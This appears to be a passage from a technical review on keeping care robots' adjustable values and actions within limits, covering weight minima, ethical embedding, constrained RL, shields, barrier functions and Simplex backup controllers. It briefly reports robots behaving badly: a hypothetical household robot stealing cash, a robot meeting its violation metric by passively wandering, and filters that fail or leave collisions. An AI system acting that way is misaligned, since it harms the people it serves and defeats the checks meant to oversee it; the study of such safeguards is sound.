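A high setting for a value makes it easier for the robot to break a rule for the sake of that value and harder to break one at its expense. Logging needs an autonomy score of at least 0.1 when autonomy is set to 9, and at least 0.7 when it is set to 3. Logging scores 0.5, so it passes at 9 but fails at 3. The wellbeing score must be no lower than −0.1 when wellbeing is set to 9, and no lower than −0.7 when it is set to 3. Logging a first missed painkiller passes at 3 but fails at 9. If the resident has already missed two doses, the wellbeing score for logging falls to about −0.75, and it fails at both settings.

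The risk test is less intuitive. The robot tolerates a risk of about 0.23 at *r* = 5 and about 1.0 at *r* = 10, so a manager who chose the middle of the scale would get less than a quarter of the maximum tolerance. The published algorithm also measures risk as the largest product of a probability and a wellbeing score, which would find a good outcome instead of a bad one. The formula is probably missing a minus sign.

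The expert may also object to something the rules require, such as a report that the expert considers unacceptable because it harms the resident's autonomy. The robot then drops the report if the report's autonomy score is below (*C* − 10)/10, where *C* is the robot's autonomy setting, or if its risk is too high. Reporting has an autonomy score of −0.7, so it passes the autonomy test only if *C* is 3 or lower. A robot with autonomy set to 9 therefore drops the report.

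### What the settings changed in simulation

Ramanayake and Nallur simulated four robots that differed only in their settings. The simulated resident kept snoozing and acknowledging reminders to take her medicine but never took it.

| Missed medicine | Autonomy first, cautious | Autonomy first, risk-taking | Moderate | Wellbeing first, risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller, first miss | Keeps reminding | Logs after two follow-ups | Logs after two follow-ups | Reports after one follow-up |
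| Painkiller, two earlier misses | Keeps reminding | Logs after one follow-up | Keeps reminding | Reports at once |
| Blood-pressure medicine, first miss | Reports after two follow-ups | Reports after two follow-ups | Reports after two follow-ups | Reports at once |
| Blood-pressure medicine, two earlier misses | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once |
| Insulin, with or without earlier misses | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once |

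The settings made a large difference for painkillers but none for insulin, because the expert agreed with the rule that the robot should report a missed dose of insulin. The expert's judgments therefore limited the robot's values more firmly than the settings did, so the limits depend heavily on one practitioner's opinions.

The settings can also leave a robot without a good option. When the resident had already missed two painkillers, the moderate robot rejected logging because it would harm her wellbeing too much and reporting because it would reduce her autonomy too much, so it kept reminding her. By the robot's own scores, a seventh follow-up would be as bad for her autonomy as reporting her, and a tenth follow-up would be as bad as physically restraining her. The simulation stopped after 29 steps, before the robot had followed up that many times.

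Two ethicists rated each robot in each case from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). Their 48 ratings averaged 4.1, and the only one below 3 was a 2 for the moderate robot's repeated reminders. This is encouraging, but Ramanayake and Nallur had asked the ethicists to consider the robot's character, its rules and the expert's opinion. The ratings therefore partly measure whether each robot behaved in character, and a resident might judge the same behaviour differently.

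One ethicist gave both autonomy-first robots only a 3 for immediately reporting the third missed dose of blood-pressure medicine. The ethicist expected robots with such extreme characters to favour autonomy even against the expert's advice. Ramanayake and Nallur defend the robots' restraint as a safety measure. They and the ethicist disagree about how far a setting should be able to shift a robot's values, and more simulations wouldn't resolve that.

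No settings can produce certain combinations of behaviour. For example, staff who suspect that a resident is hoarding painkillers might want the robot to report a missed painkiller immediately, but be content for it to log a missed blood-pressure tablet after two follow-ups. A wellbeing setting high enough to produce the first behaviour would prevent the second. People can also edit the expert cases, but the edited judgments must still pass the tests that the character settings impose.

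The robot can override both of its rules, so they are defaults, and the algorithm contains no hard limit. Suppose the robot could hold the resident's wrist and the expert cases favoured doing so. If she hadn't told the robot to let go, holding her would break neither rule, and the algorithm would accept it without checking the character settings. If she had told it to let go, the autonomy test would block the hold at every setting above 0.

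### A minimum weight for safety

Another way to restrict a robot's values is to let people change the weights as long as one of them, such as the weight on safety, stays above a minimum. This minimum may not limit how dangerously the robot can behave.

Suppose that a robot is carrying soup to a resident and can take a short cut through a crowded corridor or go the long way round. The short cut scores 0.2 for safety and 1.0 for convenience. The long way scores 1.0 for safety and 0.3 for convenience. The designer has set a minimum weight of 0.4 on safety, and the residents, who like their soup hot, have chosen exactly that. The totals are

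short cut: 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.68

long way: 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58.

The robot takes the short cut through the corridor, even though its weight on safety meets the designer's minimum. It goes the long way only if that weight is above about 0.47, which is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.8), where 0.7 is the short cut's advantage in convenience and 0.8 is the long way's advantage in safety.

Raising the minimum to 0.5 would solve this case, but the weight required depends on the options. If another short cut scored 0.8 for safety and 1.0 for convenience, the robot would take it unless safety had a weight above 0.78. Taking that short cut may be fine for one bowl of soup, but a robot that accepts a small danger thirty times a day may end up hurting someone. The required weight also depends on how the designer scales the scores. If convenience ran from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the robot would take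 the first short cut at any safety weight below about 0.64.

A minimum weight can work when the designer knows all the options and how they score. In the earlier example, forced medication was rated 1 for wellbeing and −5 for autonomy, and the robot would force the tablets on the resident only if the weight on autonomy fell below about 0.019. A minimum of 0.02 would therefore have been enough to make the robot choose reporting instead. But it would protect her only while those ratings held. If someone changed the autonomy rating for forced medication from −5 to −2, the required minimum would rise to about 0.045.

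For the soup, it would be simpler to set a minimum for the action's safety score than for the weight. A rule against taking any route that scores below 0.5 for safety would let the residents set the weights however they liked and still exclude the first short cut. The rule would still depend on the robot's estimate of how crowded the corridor was.

### A weight large enough to guarantee priority

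If a minimum weight has to suit all the robot's options, engineers could try to calculate it from those options. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) shows how to do this for a program that learns by trial and error, using a method called *ethical embedding*.

The program receives a reward for its own task, a penalty for breaking norms, and a bonus for praiseworthy actions. Keeping the penalties separate from the bonuses prevents the program from making up for violations by earning bonuses. A *policy* is a rule for which action the program takes in each situation. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call a policy ethical if no other policy has a lower total penalty or a higher total bonus. They want the ethical policy that does best at the task.

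The program learns from a single reward,

task reward + *w* × (penalties + praise).

The theorem is that if at least one ethical policy exists, some value of *w* is large enough that every policy with the highest total is ethical and does as well at the task as any ethical policy can. Any unethical policy has a worse ethical total than an ethical one, so its overall total is lower once *w* is large enough. Because the model has a finite number of situations and actions, it has a finite number of fixed policies, and the engineer can choose a *w* large enough to rule out every unethical one.

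Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested this in a small grid world called the Public Civility Game. Rubbish blocks the program's way to its destination. The program gets 20 points when it arrives and loses 1 at every other step. It also gets 10 ethical points for pushing the rubbish into a bin and loses 10 for throwing it at another agent. Their algorithm found three policies that could be best, depending on *w*.

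| Policy | Task | Penalties | Praise | Total at *w* = 0.1 | Total at *w* = 0.5 | Total at *w* = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | **3.67** | −0.33 | −2.43 |
| Doesn't hit the other agent, but doesn't use the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 2.27 | **2.27** | 2.27 |
| Puts the rubbish in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.83 | 1.79 | **2.29** |

The program stops throwing rubbish at the other agent once the weight *w* passes 0.24, and it starts using the bin once *w* passes 0.7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give 0.71 as a sufficient weight. A program trained in the resulting environment learned to take the rubbish to the bin.

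The theorem is about the best policy, but a learning program may only get close to it. According to *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), the guarantee applies once the program has learned a good enough approximation. At *w* = 0.71, the best policy leads by only about 0.02 points, so a program that came within 0.03 points of the best total might still leave the rubbish lying around. At *w* = 2, the lead would be about 3.1 points. An engineer who wants some room for error should therefore choose a weight well above the minimum.

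The calculation also holds only for the task rewards the engineer used. If someone doubled every task reward to make the program hurry, the required weight would double to 1.4, and a program with the old weight of 0.71 would stop using the bin. For a robot with adjustable values, the engineer would have to set a maximum task reward and calculate the ethical weight for that maximum.

The condition that an ethical policy exists excludes many of the conflicts that care robots face. Suppose the medicine robot loses ethical points for reporting a resident without her consent and gains them when a report leads to timely treatment. If only an unwanted report can get her treated, no policy can both minimize penalties and maximize praise, so the theorem doesn't apply. Ethical embedding can stop the robot from putting its task ahead of ethics, but it can't resolve a conflict between autonomy and wellbeing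 if the designer hasn't.

Putting ethical rewards first also enforces whatever those rewards contain. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) discusses an older thought experiment by Abel and colleagues, in which a program is unsure whether it is ethical to bake cakes for people or to kill them. It can ask a companion first, and if the answer is killing, it gets 3 points for killing three people. A proof that this program always puts ethics first would not show that it is safe, because its ethical rewards can favor killing.

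Even so, Knoks and Slavkovik count the separate ethical reward as a strength, because it provides a standard for calling a policy moral. They contrast this with a Pac-Man program by Noothigattu and colleagues. One policy maximises points, another imitates demonstrations in which Pac-Man does not eat the ghosts, and a setting influences which policy controls Pac-Man at each moment. Depending on the setting, Pac-Man either avoided eating ghosts or scored more points. But the rewards learned from the demonstrations mix the game's points with the penalty for eating ghosts, so nobody can say which part of the behaviour is supposed to be ethical.

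The amount of computation is another obstacle, because the algorithm has to find every policy that could be best for some weight, and a care home is much more complex than a grid with one piece of rubbish. In a later paper, Rodriguez-Soto, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) say that a version for several learning agents works only on small problems, and propose an extension that uses deep learning.

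### Strict priority orderings

A designer can also put the values in a strict order instead of weighting them. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents algorithms that first look for the policies with the highest total for the most important reward, then for those among them that do best on the second reward, and so on. The paper uses Asimov's laws as an example of a task that, in general, has no straightforward single reward. It also proves that its algorithms converge, meaning they settle on a solution as learning continues.

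Ethical embedding doesn't contradict this, because it shows that a single reward can enforce a priority in a finite model if someone calculates the right weight. In the Public Civility Game, a strict order with ethics first would also lead the agent to put the garbage in the bin. But doubling the task reward can make a barely sufficient weight too small, while it has no effect on a strict order, where the task matters only when the ethical totals are equal.

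The drawback of that independence is that the lower values might hardly ever affect what the robot does. If safety strictly comes first, an option rated 0.91 for safety beats one rated 0.90, even if the second would make the resident much happier. The lower values matter only when options tie on safety, and exact ties are rare when scores come from sensors and predictions. Such a robot might never bring anyone hot soup, for example, because of the slight risk of burns.

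Thresholds can help because they let the robot choose by convenience among all the options that are safe enough, as in Bremner and colleagues' decision module. But Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that the few earlier methods for learning with a strict order of priorities were rules of thumb without guarantees and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

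The Bellman equation, the usual equation for reinforcement learning, lets a program work out the best action in each situation from the rewards still to come. It doesn't apply when there is a threshold on the total reward, because the best action can then depend on what has already happened. For example, if a robot may take two small risks a day, a third is unacceptable even in a situation where the first was fine. Tercan and Prabhu propose fixes and a new algorithm, which they say could solve these problems.

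A more flexible trade-off can also be faster. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, a forum post on AI safety, reports that a program making a cautious but flexible trade-off between alignment and performance solved a toy problem called BreakableBottles faster than one that had to reach an alignment threshold before performance counted. This is only one experiment, and speed may not be what people want most from a robot that handles their medicine.

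Strict orders help designers who want to limit value flexibility, because a few values can be arranged in only a few ways. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, extend ethical embedding to several values ranked in order. Their example is a driverless vehicle whose values are safety, comfort and achievement, where achievement is the vehicle's own objective. The vehicle behaves differently depending on the order. Three values have six possible orders, but according to Knoks and Slavkovik, this line of work never puts achievement first, which leaves four. An engineer could examine the vehicle's behaviour under all four and offer them as options.

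One of Knoks and Slavkovik's two objections to such orders is that a fixed order gives two values the same relative importance in every situation. They point out that saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise, but that in other situations a promise may matter more than someone's welfare. The same problem arises in the medicine case, where wellbeing should probably come before autonomy for insulin but after it for a vitamin. A designer could use a different order for each kind of medicine, but someone would then have to decide where each order applies.

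Their other objection is that achievement isn't a moral value, so ranking it above a moral value lets self-interest take priority. A vehicle that puts achievement above comfort may throw its passengers around in order to arrive sooner. This seems less serious if the passengers chose that ranking because they were late for a train than if the operator chose it to fit in more trips.

### Limits on the speed and total amount of change

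Some roboticists would leave a robot's values much more open. Rolf and Crook, in *What if*, consider robots that create goals their designers never foresaw. A household robot sent to fetch cash might steal it, because at home it has always been free to take whatever its owner wanted. They argue that no list of rules can cover every such case, and propose that the robot also learn from the reactions of people around it, with social acceptance as one of its rewards. They acknowledge that it could then pick up bad conduct as people do, and cite Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. They argue that we may have to accept human-like failings if someone builds such robots, but they don't argue that anyone should.

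A designer who wants a robot to learn from people without accepting everything they teach it could limit how fast its values change. Simulations by Reitelshöfer and colleagues give some evidence about this, although they adjusted numbers describing a character's suitability, not its values. With a high learning rate and some wrong scores in the feedback, the numbers reached the right region within eight rounds but then jumped about. At a rate of 0.02, they were stable but had moved only part of the way after 30 rounds. A moderate rate worked fairly well when 5% of the feedback was wrong.

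If a number should be 1 and someone wrongly answers 5, a learning rate of 0.2 moves it by 0.8, and a rate of 0.02 moves it by only 0.08. Later correct answers can easily repair the smaller error. But if the wrong answers keep coming, a low rate only delays the shift. Starting from 1, the number passes the middle of the scale after 4 wrong answers at the higher rate and after 35 at the lower one. Staff who always praise the robot when a resident gives in would produce this kind of one-sided feedback.

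A cap on the total change would stop such a drift, but Reitelshöfer and colleagues didn't test one. With the ratings in the first table, the medicine robot reminds the resident again whenever the weight on autonomy is between 0.375 and about 0.57. Suppose the weight starts at 0.5. If the cap is 0.05 in either direction, the robot will always remind her. If the cap is 0.1, the weight can reach 0.6, where the robot only logs the missed dose. At a speed limit of 0.01 a week, that switch could happen in eight weeks. Because a small change in a weight can change what the robot does, a designer should check at which weights its choices change before setting the cap.

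The designer also has to measure the change from a fixed starting point. If the robot could move by 0.05 each month from the previous month's value, it could go from 0.5 to 1 in ten months without breaking the limit.

Both kinds of limit apply equally to mistakes and to real changes of mind. A resident recovering from an operation may want far more say over her medicine within two weeks, but a robot whose values can shift by only 0.01 a week would go on treating her as a patient for months. If the limits applied only to what the robot infers from her behaviour, she could still ask for a larger change directly.

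## How can actions be kept within limits while the robot runs?

Limiting how far a robot's values can shift doesn't prevent every harmful action, so designers can also limit its actions directly. The methods for doing this work the same way whatever values the robot has adopted. Each method's guarantee depends on assumptions about the robot, its sensors and the people around it.

### A cap on average cost

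In a *constrained Markov decision process*, a program counts rewards and costs separately. Rewards measure how well it does its task, and costs measure harm, such as bumping into people. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) defines the problem as finding the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a limit *d*:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ *r*ₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ *c*ₜ] ≤ *d*.

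Here *r*ₜ and *c*ₜ are the reward and the cost at step *t*, E is the average over many runs, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The reward could be a weighted sum of values such as autonomy and wellbeing. The weights don't appear in the limit, so a resident could change them without relaxing it. Giving safety a minimum weight in the reward would not guarantee that the limit stays fixed when the other weights change.

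But the limit applies only to the average. Suppose a robot carries soup to residents 30 times a day, and its designer allows an average cost of 0.01 per trip. If a light bump has a cost of 1, the robot can meet the limit exactly by bumping into someone once in every 100 trips, or about twice a week. If knocking someone over has a cost of 100, the robot can instead meet the limit exactly by doing that once in every 10,000 trips, or about once a year.

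One remedy is to limit the probability of a bad run. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, require that the total cost of a run exceeds a limit ℓ with a probability of at most ε. A program could estimate this probability by counting bad runs, but if ε is very small it will hardly ever see one. Tangri and Calliess instead use Cantelli's inequality, which needs only the mean cost μ and its standard deviation σ:

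P(cost ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²).

With a limit of 10, a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, the probability of exceeding the limit is at most 4 / (4 + 36), or 10%. The standard deviation would have to fall to about 0.6 to guarantee a probability of at most 1%. The inequality holds for any distribution of costs, so it rules out some policies that would be safe enough. Of the methods Tangri and Calliess tested in three simulated environments, only this one reliably kept to the limit during training. A robot that satisfies the probability constraint may still exceed the limit on some runs, as long as those runs are rare enough.

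These methods also shape the policy during training, and nothing checks its commands afterwards. A robot that learned to keep within its cost limit among slow-moving residents might exceed it on a ward full of hurrying nurses. Developers still use this approach for robots run by a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into movements. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes one such training method, SafeVLA. *ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that limits on expected cost leave some violations or make robots too cautious. Its own method separates pursuing rewards in safe situations from recovering near unsafe ones. It cut the cumulative safety cost by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 0.13 over SafeVLA, but lowering the cost does not guarantee that the robot always stays within a limit.

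### Shields that remove unsafe actions

A *shield* is a program that checks each action against a rule before the robot carries it out. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must be true always, next or until something else happens. They combine the rule with a rough model of the robot's surroundings to make a game. In this game, the surroundings can change in any way the model allows, however unhelpful to the robot, and the robot loses if it ever breaks the rule. The shield permits only actions after which the robot can still avoid losing.

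Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and up to 1 litre flows out. Once the valve opens or closes, it has to stay that way for at least three seconds. The shield blocks a learning program from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. From 94 litres, the fastest inflow would fill the tank in the three seconds before the valve could close again.

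A shield for a care robot must act ahead of time in the same way. If the robot must be out of the bedroom by ten o'clock and may need two minutes to leave, the shield has to make it start leaving by 9:58, whereas a monitor that reacted only at ten would be too late.

Shields also work well with value weights, because the weights can change how the robot ranks its actions but can't make it take one that the shield forbids. In one version, the learning program ranks the actions and the shield carries out the first safe one. Suppose the medicine robot may not report a missed dose without the resident's consent, and may give at most three reminders per dose. With the invented ratings used earlier and a weight of 0.2 on autonomy, the robot ranks reporting first, reminding second and logging third. If the resident hasn't consented, the shield removes reporting, so the robot reminds her. After the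 third reminder, it logs the missed dose. With a weight of 0.8, it would have logged the missed dose anyway.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield enforces its rule, always leaves at least one action available and blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some world that fits the model. The proof holds however the learning program works, but it depends on the model. If the tank started filling at 3 litres a second, 93 litres would no longer be a safe level.

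If the surroundings do something the model rules out, the game counts this as a win for the robot, so the shield allows every action from then on. This makes sense in a proof, since no guarantee can cover behavior outside the model, but in a care home it would remove the protection just when something unexpected had happened. A designer would want to add a separate response for that case, such as having the robot slow down and call someone.

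### Speed limits that depend on distance

Shields suit actions that a program can list, such as opening a valve. For continuous movement, engineers often use a *control barrier function*. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to work by Nagumo in the 1940s. An engineer defines a function *h* that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The robot may then use only commands that satisfy

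d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive number in the simplest case. So *h* may fall while it is large, but it has to fall more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it may not fall at all.

Suppose that a robot is approaching a person who is standing still, and that it must keep at least 0.5 m away. Then *h* is the distance minus 0.5. If the robot approaches at speed *v*, the distance shrinks at *v*, so d*h*/d*t* = −*v*. With α = 1 per second, the condition becomes

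*v* ≤ distance − 0.5.

The following table shows what happens if the robot would like to move at 0.8 m/s.

| Distance | Highest permitted speed | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | Approaches at 0.8 m/s, as planned |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | Slows to 0.5 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 m/s | Slows to 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | Stops |
| 0.4 m | −0.1 m/s | Backs away at 0.1 m/s |

The limit starts to restrict the robot at 1.3 m. Three seconds later the robot is about 0.54 m away, and in theory it gets ever closer to 0.5 m without reaching it. The last row shows that if a sensor error or a push puts the robot too close, the same condition makes it retreat.

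A safety filter based on this condition takes each command from the robot's main controller and finds the closest one that satisfies the condition. The main controller can be anything, including a neural network, so the method suits robots whose behaviour can change a lot. When the task and the safety limit conflict, Ames and colleagues use a slack variable to relax the task requirement, but never the limit.

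The method can also adapt somewhat to people's values. A resident who finds robots unnerving could choose α = 0.5, and the robot would begin to slow down at 2.1 m instead of 1.3 m. The minimum distance of 0.5 m would stay the same.

A higher α needs better brakes, though. With α = 2, the robot would keep moving at 0.8 m/s until it was 0.9 m from her. If it can slow by only 0.5 m/s each second, it needs 0.64 m to stop, so it would end up 0.26 m from her. The guarantee assumes that the motors can always carry out a permitted command, that the engineer's equations describe how the robot moves, and that the robot knows the distance.

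Ames and colleagues describe a way to allow for weak brakes. The engineer chooses an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking hard or swerving, and defines *h* as the smallest safety margin the robot would reach if it started that manoeuvre now. For braking, *h* is the distance minus 0.5 m minus the stopping distance. The robot then treats some positions as unsafe even though it isn't yet too close to anyone.

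### Switching to a backup controller

In the *Simplex architecture*, a high-performance controller runs the robot until a monitor detects that it is about to violate a limit, and then a simpler backup takes over. Engineers can verify the backup, though they may be unable to verify the main controller. Crenshaw (2008) traces the design to "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts the abrupt switch between controllers with filters that adjust commands gradually.

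For the soup robot, the backup could be to brake. At 0.8 m/s, with the weak brakes of the last example, the robot needs 0.64 m to stop, so the monitor has to switch to the backup before the robot is within 1.14 m of someone standing still. If switching takes a tenth of a second, the robot covers another 0.08 m, so the switch has to start before it is within 1.22 m. The guarantee holds if the monitor has accurate information about the robot's state and switches while the backup can still succeed.

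In the traditional design, the backup keeps control once it takes over. That may be fine in an emergency, but a robot that stopped for a passing wheelchair would never finish its round. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds rules for returning control to the main controller, and retrains that controller after it proposes an unsafe action.

It can also be hard to prove in advance that a backup is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with checks while the system runs, so neither the main controller nor the backup needs to be reliable by itself. In one case study, neural networks kept a group of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

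The more situations engineers can show that the backup can handle, the more freedom the main controller gets. If they can show this only for slow speeds and wide corridors, the backup will take over constantly. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, give a mobile robot several backup controllers and work out during operation which situations they can recover from. The system stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults and when the main controller had learned by imitating examples. The researchers point out that safety filters have a different weakness, chattering, in which commands switch rapidly back and forth near the limit.

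### How well filters work with learned robots

Robots that learn their movements need safeguards around people. *HARP-Bench* (2026) compares four learned policies, without filters, on 37 tasks around active humans. The most successful policy completed only 19% of its attempts without a collision. Another had the lowest collision rate, 0.102, but succeeded in only 10% of attempts.

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) adds a barrier-function filter to a VLA model that controls a robot arm. The filter uses a map of the occupied space from depth sensors to calculate an *h* that is zero on every obstacle and positive in the free space between them. It applies the condition to hundreds of points on the arm and anything it is holding. The paper compares this filter with the one from *VLSA* (2025), which protects only the end of the arm and only against the obstacle it is most likely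 to hit.

| Share of 1,600 simulated attempts | No filter | VLSA filter | VLPSA filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 49.1% | 68.1% | 55.5% |
| Avoided collisions | 23.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% |
| Did both | 18.3% | 54.4% | 52.1% |

Both filters improved success overall because collisions often ruin a task. The stricter filter had a third as many collisions as the other but completed fewer tasks, and the two were about equal at completing tasks without a collision. In the tests that varied the target object, the VLPSA filter lowered success from 49.5% to 39.0%. A filter can block a movement but can't make a new plan, so sometimes, after the filter had pushed the arm off its planned path, the model kept directing it toward an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

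In principle, the filter should have prevented every collision. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the remaining ones to obstacles that the sensors didn't detect, objects that slipped in the gripper, and quirks of the simulator. Without the part of the filter that protects the held object, the arm avoided collisions in only 76.7% of attempts. The team also ran the filter on a real arm, which put a banana in a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The arm hit nothing, but one continuous trial can't establish a violation rate.

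*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports rates for a real robot with a person. A four-legged robot played a game in which an attacker tries to cross a line that a defender guards. The robot lost if it fell over, left the field or caused a collision. Wu and colleagues first trained a safety filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the robot to play with the filter switched on.

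This robot played ten trials in each role. It avoided violations in 80% of trials as attacker and 90% as defender, and achieved its goal in 70% of trials in both roles. A robot trained with constrained policy optimization committed a violation in all ten trials as attacker. It committed none as defender, but only because it wandered passively across the field, and it never stopped the human. It would have ranked as the best defender if violations were the only measure. The game is far more aggressive than life in a care home, but it is one of the few tests in which a person tried hard to make the robot fail.

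Adding the same filter to an already trained robot worked less well. In a simulated version with equal roles, it raised the share of games without a violation by up to 22.4 percentage points, but win rates changed by at most 7.4 points. In the attack-and-defence version, one policy's win rate fell from 68.1% to 46.0%, while its safety stayed at about 69%. These policies had not learned to work with the filter, so they kept choosing actions that it had to correct.

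This is a problem for robots with flexible values. A resident's new weights could lead the robot to propose actions it never tried with the filter on. The limit would hold as well as before, but the robot might get stuck more often, and its developers might have to retrain it with the filter after a large change in its values.

A safety filter can make a robot less safe. *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026) describes a learned filter for robots that handle soft objects. In a transport task, 57.8% of the robot's runs were safe without a filter, 18.2% with a filter trained beforehand and then left unchanged, and 80.2% with one that kept adapting to the robot. A filter can keep learning without changing a hard limit if people fix which states the robot must avoid and the filter learns which commands would lead to them.

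### Limits that no sensor can measure

Dignity, like insistence, has no unit of measurement, so none of these methods can protect it directly. For example, a robot can stay 0.5 m away from a resident and still violate her dignity by telling her visitors that she has wet the bed. Deception is also hard to limit, because it depends on what the robot believes and what the listener will conclude.

Designers can turn part of such a limit into a rule that a shield can check. For example, the robot may say "I've told the nurse" only if it has sent the report. This rule would prevent one kind of lie, but not a true statement that misleads, such as telling a resident "the nurse may come by tonight" to frighten her into taking her tablets.

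Another approach uses a model to judge the situation. ShieldVLA has a vision-language model score camera images against a written list of safety criteria, and the robot learns from these scores to recognise unsafe situations. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) presents a filter that takes its limits in words, so one filter can enforce many different limits. In theory, a nurse could tell it not to embarrass anyone, but the tests covered simpler limits, such as avoiding collisions and doing steps in the right order. The filter reduced collisions, but when it worked from images instead of exact positions, collision rates stayed high in two of the tasks, which involved grabbing and wiping.

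A filter of this kind always acts on its estimate, even when the estimate is wrong. If a model can't reliably detect from images that an arm is about to hit something, it is unlikely to detect when a joke humiliates someone. For now, an ethical layer can consider such judgments when it ranks the permitted actions, but it can't guarantee that the robot will never offend anyone.

### When the robot misjudges where people are

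A filter keeps the robot a minimum distance from people's estimated positions. If the robot's distance readings can be wrong by up to 0.2 m, an engineer can set that minimum to 0.7 m so that the true distance never falls below 0.5 m. But then the robot may stop as far as 0.9 m away, which could be too far to hand someone a glass of water.

Wilkinson and colleagues' guarantee depends on this kind of caution because it assumes that the map never shows an obstacle as smaller than it is. They used two laser scanners and two stereo cameras around one table, so that one sensor could often detect what another missed. A robot that carries all its sensors on its body would have more blind spots, and a margin can't protect a person the robot hasn't detected.

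Outdated information is also dangerous. A person walking at 1.2 m/s moves 12 cm in a tenth of a second. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) tests a filter with obstacles that move more slowly than the robot's arm for 1.5 seconds. Even at that speed, the filter has to update their positions at every control step, 20 times a second, to avoid collisions. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding a fast enough obstacle would require the arm to exceed its speed limit, even with a perfect map.

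Some comparisons give filters information that a home robot wouldn't have. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) tests in simulation a filter that uses only the robot's own observations to navigate around a moving human. The two rival filters receive the human's true position. A care home that wants to buy a filter should ask how it performed with the sensors the robot will carry.

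### When no action is permitted

In the earlier example, the person stood still. If she walks towards the robot at 0.5 m/s, her movement shrinks the distance too, and the condition becomes

*v* ≤ distance − 0.5 − 0.5.

At 0.7 m, the highest permitted velocity is −0.3 m/s, so the robot has to back away. If a wall is behind it, a second limit forbids backing away, and no command satisfies both limits.

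Designers can look for such conflicts before the robot runs. The game behind a shield shows which situations allow the robot to always keep its rules, and the shield then keeps the robot out of all other situations. For example, it might stop a robot from entering a dead-end corridor when someone could follow it in. But people can corner a robot almost anywhere, so if the model lets them walk wherever they like, there may be no safe situations left.

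One solution is to limit only what the robot is responsible for. In the two-robot version of Wu and colleagues' game, a collision counts against whichever robot was closing in faster. A care home could similarly require that the robot never moves towards anyone who is within 0.5 m. The robot can always obey this rule by standing still, even when its back is to the wall. The new rule protects people less than the old one, though, since someone could still trip over the robot.

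Filters also need a rule for situations where every command breaks a limit. If Wu and colleagues' filter finds no safe action near the proposed one, it uses a fallback policy learned in training. *FAITH* (2026) describes a filter that instead tries to minimise the worst harm it predicts. This filter is learned and has no formal guarantee. It was demonstrated on a humanoid robot, but without harm statistics. Minimising harm is sensible when a robot is falling and can choose only where to land. However, someone must decide how much weight to give the harm from each outcome, and this part of the system was meant to work without such weights.

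Conflicts between rules about people are harder to resolve in this way. Suppose that the medicine robot may never report a missed dose without consent, but must report every missed dose of insulin. If a resident misses her insulin and refuses consent, the robot has to break one of the rules. Designers can rank the rules in advance, for example by giving the insulin rule priority. The consent rule is then a default with a stated exception, so calling it a hard limit would mislead residents.

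### When standing still does harm

Stopping is a robot's usual fallback and often the right one. But a robot that stops in a doorway can block a stretcher, and one that stops while helping someone out of bed may leave her half standing. The passive defender in Wu and colleagues' trials shows how easily a robot can stay within its limits by doing nothing useful.

Ames and colleagues distinguish safety properties, which require that bad things never happen, from liveness properties, which require that good things eventually happen. Shields and barrier functions enforce only safety properties. "The robot eventually reports a missed insulin dose" is a liveness property, and no monitor could ever detect a violation, because the robot might still report the dose later. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property. If the robot must report the missed dose within ten minutes, a shield can detect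 when time is running out and block every action except reporting.

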